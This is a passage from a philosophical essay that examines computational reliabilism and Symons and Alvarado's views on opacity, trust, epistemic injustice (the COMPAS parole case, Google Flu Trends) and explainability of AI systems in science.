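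Véliz and colleagues also point to a tension between Durán and Jongsma's claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency (making an algorithm's inner workings interpretable) and their statement elsewhere that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. Abhishek Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomes Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism but thinks they confuse different types of opacity. In machine learning, opacity usually refers to the mismatch between calculations with a great many variables and the scale on which people reason. Mishra finds it unclear why existing transparency methods should be insufficient against this kind of opacity.

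Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that their list of indicators has no fixed order and can be extended, for instance with a measure of how uncertain the algorithm's outputs are. They repeat that nobody has to look inside the algorithm, which seems to withdraw the claim that transparency is necessary. They do not discuss the factory. An open list suits many kinds of algorithm, but a hospital cannot use it to determine when it has checked enough.

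### From four sources to three types of indicator

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to algorithms throughout science and replaces the four sources with three types of reliability indicator. The first, technical performance, includes validation and the history of techniques. The second, scientific practice, includes expert knowledge and the extent to which an algorithm incorporates accepted concepts, theories and causal relations. The third, the "social construction of reliability", covers the debates in which scientists compare an output with other knowledge and decide which errors they can tolerate.

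Durán also writes that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases if those cases arise, and "not merely a matter of track record". A system could have this propensity before anyone had used it, or lack it despite a long run of lucky successes.

Durán's main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC. Durán treats this as 95% accuracy, but AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, which they took as evidence that its original success was genuine. Durán replies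 that they still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face, since the network had no connection to what researchers know about crime.

This brings Durán much closer to Symons and Alvarado, because good performance is no longer enough without a link to scientific knowledge. But researchers can make that link after the algorithm has produced its result. If an algorithm that only analyses data proposes a drug, researchers may be justified in believing the proposal once they have related it to what they know about the disease and clinical trials have supported it.

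The social indicators are less convincing. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and Durán counts the debate that followed as an indicator of reliability. Such a debate can expose errors or lead engineers to correct them. Scientists' acceptance of an output may also be evidence that it is accurate, but it does not make the output more accurate.

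Symons's co-author Alvarado (2024) raises three problems for computational reliabilism in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, written for the same book as Durán's chapter. The first is how warrant passes from one thing to another and what makes an indicator grounds for crediting reliability. The second is whether anyone can assess an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. The third is opacity about errors. Symons is not an author of Alvarado's chapter, but this third problem continues a theme of his work with Horner.

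### The reliabilist's best reply

A reliabilist can argue that Symons's three grounds for trust matter only because they are evidence of reliability. Good engineering reduces mistakes, for example, and theory makes success in new conditions more likely. If so, Symons and Alvarado have listed some important indicators of reliability but have not offered an alternative to reliabilism. A reliabilist can also answer their complaint about past success, since Durán agrees that a good record is not enough.

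This is persuasive as an account of when to believe a result. Symons and Alvarado can still object that the mechanical oracle's owners have reliable predictions but lack the understanding that scientists want.

They can also point out that Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. Suppose the classifier passes every technical test at the second hospital, but radiologists cannot connect its labels with any known sign of the disease. Durán's theory does not settle whether the tests outweigh the missing knowledge. His treatment of the drug example suggests he would ask for a clinical trial. Symons and Alvarado would have reason to ask for one too, since they want empirical evidence.

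## What does Symons's view imply for explainability and trustworthy AI?

Symons's arguments about software error concern code that people wrote. The behavior of an image classifier or a language model depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that a training program sets automatically. An argument about conditional statements does not obviously apply to weights.

### From written code to learned weights

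Some of the argument applies to neural networks, because the programs that collect the data, train the network and run it are ordinary software and contain the usual mistakes. If a faulty line of code swaps the labels on a tenth of the training examples, the network will still train and run, and no error message will appear.

According to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, machine learning models are highly opaque in Humphreys's sense. They have too many weights for anyone to monitor the training, and people cannot easily tell which patterns a finished model uses by inspecting it. In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) also apply the idea to machine learning, and call opacity "almost intractably difficult" in many systems based on neural networks.

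But errors in a neural network differ from errors in code. A faulty line of code doesn't do what the programmer intended, whereas nobody intended any particular value for a weight. A network more often goes wrong because it has learned a pattern that holds in its training data but not elsewhere.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues against relying on a track record, and the argument fits this kind of failure better than Symons's path counting does. Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples, then test it on other examples drawn at random from the same source. Duede argues that a good test score is not enough, because training can produce many models that score equally well but behave very differently in use. Suppose two classifiers each label 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. If they have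 no mistakes in common, they disagree about 100 of the images, and we can't tell from their scores which will do better on images from another source.

Duede also points out that extreme events are often more common in real data than in a bell curve, so a test set can miss many of them. A large random test still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, whatever the shape of the data, so the problem is more serious when the size of a mistake matters and not just how often the model fails. A model of flood losses could be nearly right in 999 years out of 1,000 and still bankrupt an insurer through one large error in the remaining year.

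Good engineering, one of Symons and Alvarado's three grounds for trust, must then include the choice of training data. In the review essay *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) notes that selecting and preparing data involves moral, political and epistemic decisions. A team could write flawless training code and still produce a bad model by choosing poor examples.

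### Google Flu Trends

Symons and Alvarado use Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, as their example of a data-driven system that failed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracked flu through clinic reports, which could take days to arrive. Google hoped to estimate flu levels almost immediately from how often people searched for certain words. The method relied on terms whose search frequency rose and fell with flu, and it did not require anyone to know why.

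Symons and Alvarado chose the example to oppose the idea that enough data makes theory unnecessary. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) similarly argues that machine learning cannot begin to draw inferences without some conceptual or theoretical resources.

Flu Trends missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and Google changed the algorithm. Its later estimates were usually too high. Symons and Alvarado, citing a 2014 paper by David Lazer and colleagues, say that 100 out of 108 estimates were too high in the 2011–12 flu season. But the estimates were weekly, so 108 of them cover just over two years, far longer than one flu season.

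Researchers disagree about the causes. Some blame the timing of the 2009 outbreak, which came outside the normal flu season, when people were less likely to search for the usual terms. Others blame differences in age and region in the periods Google used to fit the model. Lazer and colleagues suggest that Google neglected standard statistical methods and that its changes to the search engine altered what people typed. They support the second suggestion by pointing to a surge in errors around the time of reported changes.

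None of these explanations involves a coding error. Symons and Alvarado say that the software behind Flu Trends also has path complexity, which is probably true of any system that large, but they give no evidence that an untested path caused the bad estimates. The case gives much stronger support to their doubts about relying on past success. The correlations Google found in old searches were useful only while people kept searching the same way, and Google itself may have changed how people searched.

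It also shows that people can find and reduce a system's errors without understanding the system. Researchers discovered the errors by comparing the estimates with clinic reports. When 100 of 108 errors are in the same direction, engineers can reduce them by adjusting the estimates to match those reports, even if nobody knows the cause. This adjustment was possible only because the clinics kept reporting.

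### Wronging people as knowers

In their 2022 paper, Symons and Alvarado apply the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice to systems that judge individuals. Epistemic injustice means wronging someone in their capacity as a knower, and Fricker describes two forms. In testimonial injustice, people give someone's word too little credit because of that person's social position. In hermeneutical injustice, social conditions prevent people from understanding or describing a harm they suffer. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before there was a term for it.

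Symons and Alvarado's main example is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York who applied for parole. His record showed him to be a model of rehabilitation, but the parole board turned him down because of his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. COMPAS relies partly on a questionnaire, with some questions answered by the prisoner and others by an evaluator. The company treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

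Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other inmates, and worked out that one question had probably counted heavily against him. He took this evidence to his supervisor, who agreed and wrote to the authorities asking them to reassess the score. They did not change it, and nobody let Rodriguez see how the program had weighed his answers.

Symons and Alvarado think Rodriguez suffered a hermeneutical injustice, because at first he could not find out what had happened to him. They think the supervisor suffered a testimonial harm, because his word was given less weight than the program's output. The lawyer and the board members did not understand the score either, but Symons and Alvarado think this harmed them slightly and was not unjust, because they had chosen to take part and the score was not about them. They also acknowledge that nobody outside the company can tell whether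 Rodriguez was right about the question.

Rodriguez's main obstacle was secrecy, as Symons and Alvarado acknowledge. Yet they conclude that such injustices are specific to data-driven technology, whose opacity, they suggest, "no amount of education can overcome." The example does not support so strong a conclusion. Rodriguez could have checked his suspicion if the company had published the weights. A paper form with secret scoring would also have wronged him in much the same way. A large neural network would be a better example, because publishing its weights would have helped him very little.

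Symons and Alvarado's other main example, an imaginary one, suggests that an accurate system would avoid part of the problem. A university dean uses commercial software to decide whether to make an art historian a better offer to stay. The software reports that losing her would not affect the university's reputation, and the dean believes it rather than her department head. Symons and Alvarado accept that if the software were more reliable than the department head, the dean would be right to defer to it and would not wrong the department head. In their story, the software is less reliable because it relies on citation counts and neglects exhibition catalogues, which art historians value. The dean therefore wrongs the department head as an expert, even though the department head's pay and position stay the same.

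Hermeneutical injustice is different because an accurate system can still leave people unable to understand or respond to a decision. If a risk score is correct for 95% of 1,000 prisoners, it is wrong for 50, and none of those 50 can show that their score is wrong. Symons and Alvarado's account seems to imply that the system could also wrong a prisoner whose score is correct, by leaving no way to question it. Hardly any defendant understands DNA evidence either, but a defendant's lawyer can hire an expert to challenge the laboratory. The company's secrecy denied Rodriguez anything similar.

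### Grounds for contesting a result

Symons and Alvarado object above all to the lack of what they call recourse, meaning a way to examine a result, challenge it and have it corrected. Rodriguez needed to know which answers the program had on file for him, how much each one counted, and who could change the score if an answer was wrong. He did not need any more detail about how the software worked, and even a complete account would not have helped him if the authorities had still refused to reconsider.

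This aim differs from that of much explainable AI, which tries to show why a system gave a particular output. Some of its methods build a simpler model after the fact to approximate the original. *Justifiability and AI* reports the criticism that these methods merely rationalise decisions, and argues that people should also ask whether a decision is justifiable. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, a bank's model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode. A correct explanation would identify that reason, but it would not show that the reason was a good one.

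Contesting a result still requires some accurate information about what produced it. If an explanation wrongly attributes the result to the applicant's postcode, the applicant will waste an appeal on it. A person can get better information by changing an input, running the system again and seeing whether the output changes. This works even if nobody understands the system, and Rodriguez did a rough version of it when he compared questionnaires. But changing one answer at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations of answers, and there are many more combinations to test. A form with 100 yes-or-no questions has 4,950 possible changes to two answers at once, compared with 100 single changes.

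Symons and Alvarado gave a talk called "When Does Explainability Matter?" at IACAP, a conference on computing and philosophy, in 2022. They do not seem to have published it, but the injustice paper suggests part of their answer. They see no problem with using an opaque system to sort handwritten addresses, but using one in legal proceedings may be unfair. Their work on simulation suggests that an explanation is also valuable when it helps people predict where a system will fail, for instance by revealing that a classifier of medical scans depends on marks left by one hospital's machines. However, the explanation usually comes from another program, which also needs checking.

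Since 2023 Symons has written more about AI's social effects than about its reliability. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that the ethically important consequences of chatbots will come from their effects on existing social relations. In a 2025 essay, Symons reviews a large 2020 collection on AI ethics. He says the book's most serious weakness is that it does not discuss in detail how AI and data science have already changed society and the balance of power between individuals, companies and governments. He also notes that no paper in its part on near-term ethics addresses opacity, trust or explainability. He asks how scientific authority changes when science depends on machine learning, but does not offer an answer.

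### Trust or reliance?

Philosophers often distinguish trusting something from relying on it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. If a light bulb we rely on fails, we may be disappointed, but we don't feel betrayed. A patient who trusts a doctor expects the doctor to be competent and to act in the patient's interest.

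In these terms, Symons's work on software and simulation is almost entirely about reliance. When he and Alvarado ask whether we can trust a simulation, they mean whether we have good grounds to accept its results. Their paper on injustice comes closer to what trust requires beyond reliance, because it concerns how the people who use a system treat those it judges. A company or a parole board can take responsibility for a score, but a program cannot. So a system might be reliable enough to use even if the institution using it does not deserve trust.

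Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that science needs trust in the fuller sense, because scientists cannot check all of their colleagues' work and must trust them not to be dishonest or careless. Scientists can also rely on an instrument they do not understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it, but no such person exists for essentially opaque AI. Koskinen concludes that scientists rely on these systems blindly, and that no existing account reconciles this with the role of trust in science.

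Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ortmann holds that scientists need compelling empirical evidence that the network is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly, but they do not need anyone who understands it. There was such evidence for AlphaFold2, which did very well in a 2020 competition to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

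It is unclear how far that evidence extends. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that researchers mostly accept AlphaFold's predictions without testing them, use them in further modelling, such as drug discovery, and do experiments only much later. In the 2025 version, Zakharova considers three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. Zakharova keeps the first two and rejects the third.

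Symons has not entered this debate, but his view of what reliance requires seems closer to Ortmann's than to Koskinen's. He and Alvarado ask for evidence, engineering and theory, but do not require any one person to understand the whole system. They would be stricter than Ortmann about what counts as the same context. Success with familiar kinds of protein is weaker evidence about a protein unlike any in the tests, especially if no theory explains why the network should succeed there.

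Duede argues that a model's opacity does not matter if scientists can verify its output independently. It becomes a problem when they treat the output as an established claim that only an examination of the model could justify. This resembles the old distinction between discovery (how scientists find an idea) and justification (how they support it). A chemist who uses a predicted protein shape to choose which molecules to test is using it for discovery. If the chemist publishes the shape as a finding without testing it, the justification has to come from the network.

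Philosophers also disagree about whether trust in AI requires explanations. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that some kinds of trust require them, but that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. Ning Fan replied in the same year that opaque AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's position that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis. Symons could accept Baron's position and still doubt that people often have such a basis. He would not have to agree with Fan, since none of his own three grounds for trust is an explanation of individual outputs.

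### Checked proofs and readable neurons

Symons has not written about the two developments below, so applying his view to them extends it.

AI systems now find proofs of famous open problems, and mathematicians can check these proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Duede and Davey (2025), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, argue that a proof-checker that automates human forms of checking can give people mathematical knowledge, even if the AI is entirely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey. The AI's track record doesn't matter, because a system that produced 99 bad proofs and one good one would still have proved a theorem.

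Lean is itself software, and if its proof-checking core had 5,000 lines, Symons and Horner's formula would give it about 2^500 paths, far too many to test. But specialists can read a program of that size, and other people can write independent checkers and compare the results. Confidence in Lean therefore rests on its record and also on engineering and logical theory, as Symons and Alvarado would want. People must still check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a theorem they didn't intend.

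A checked proof may also leave mathematicians without the understanding they want. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) takes up the mathematician William Thurston's point that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not merely on producing formal arguments. The owners of Alvarado's mechanical oracle also lacked understanding, but they had no way to check an answer before relying on it. Lean lets mathematicians check a proof, so they can accept the theorem before trying to understand it.

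Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, raises the question of whether these networks are essentially opaque or only opaque for now. Some neurons, the simple units that make up a network, respond to one clear thing, such as curves in an image, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can partly separate these responses with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of features that are often easier to interpret than the neurons.

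These findings weaken the claim that nobody can ever understand what a network has learned. Its runs are still hard to follow, because someone who knows what each neuron or feature does must also work out how very many of them combine to produce an answer. The meteorologist who could understand any single step of a forecast had the same problem.

Whether a network is opaque depends partly on which of its elements are epistemically relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, a large network will always be opaque to humans. But researchers might be able to show that a few dozen features determine a particular decision and that the rest hardly affect it. Someone could then know everything relevant to that decision without following the arithmetic. They would also need to know it in time for it to be useful. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities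 of LLMs*, defines opacity partly by whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps in a timely manner. An analysis that takes a research team six months would come too late for a parole hearing next week, though it might still help the prisoner appeal.
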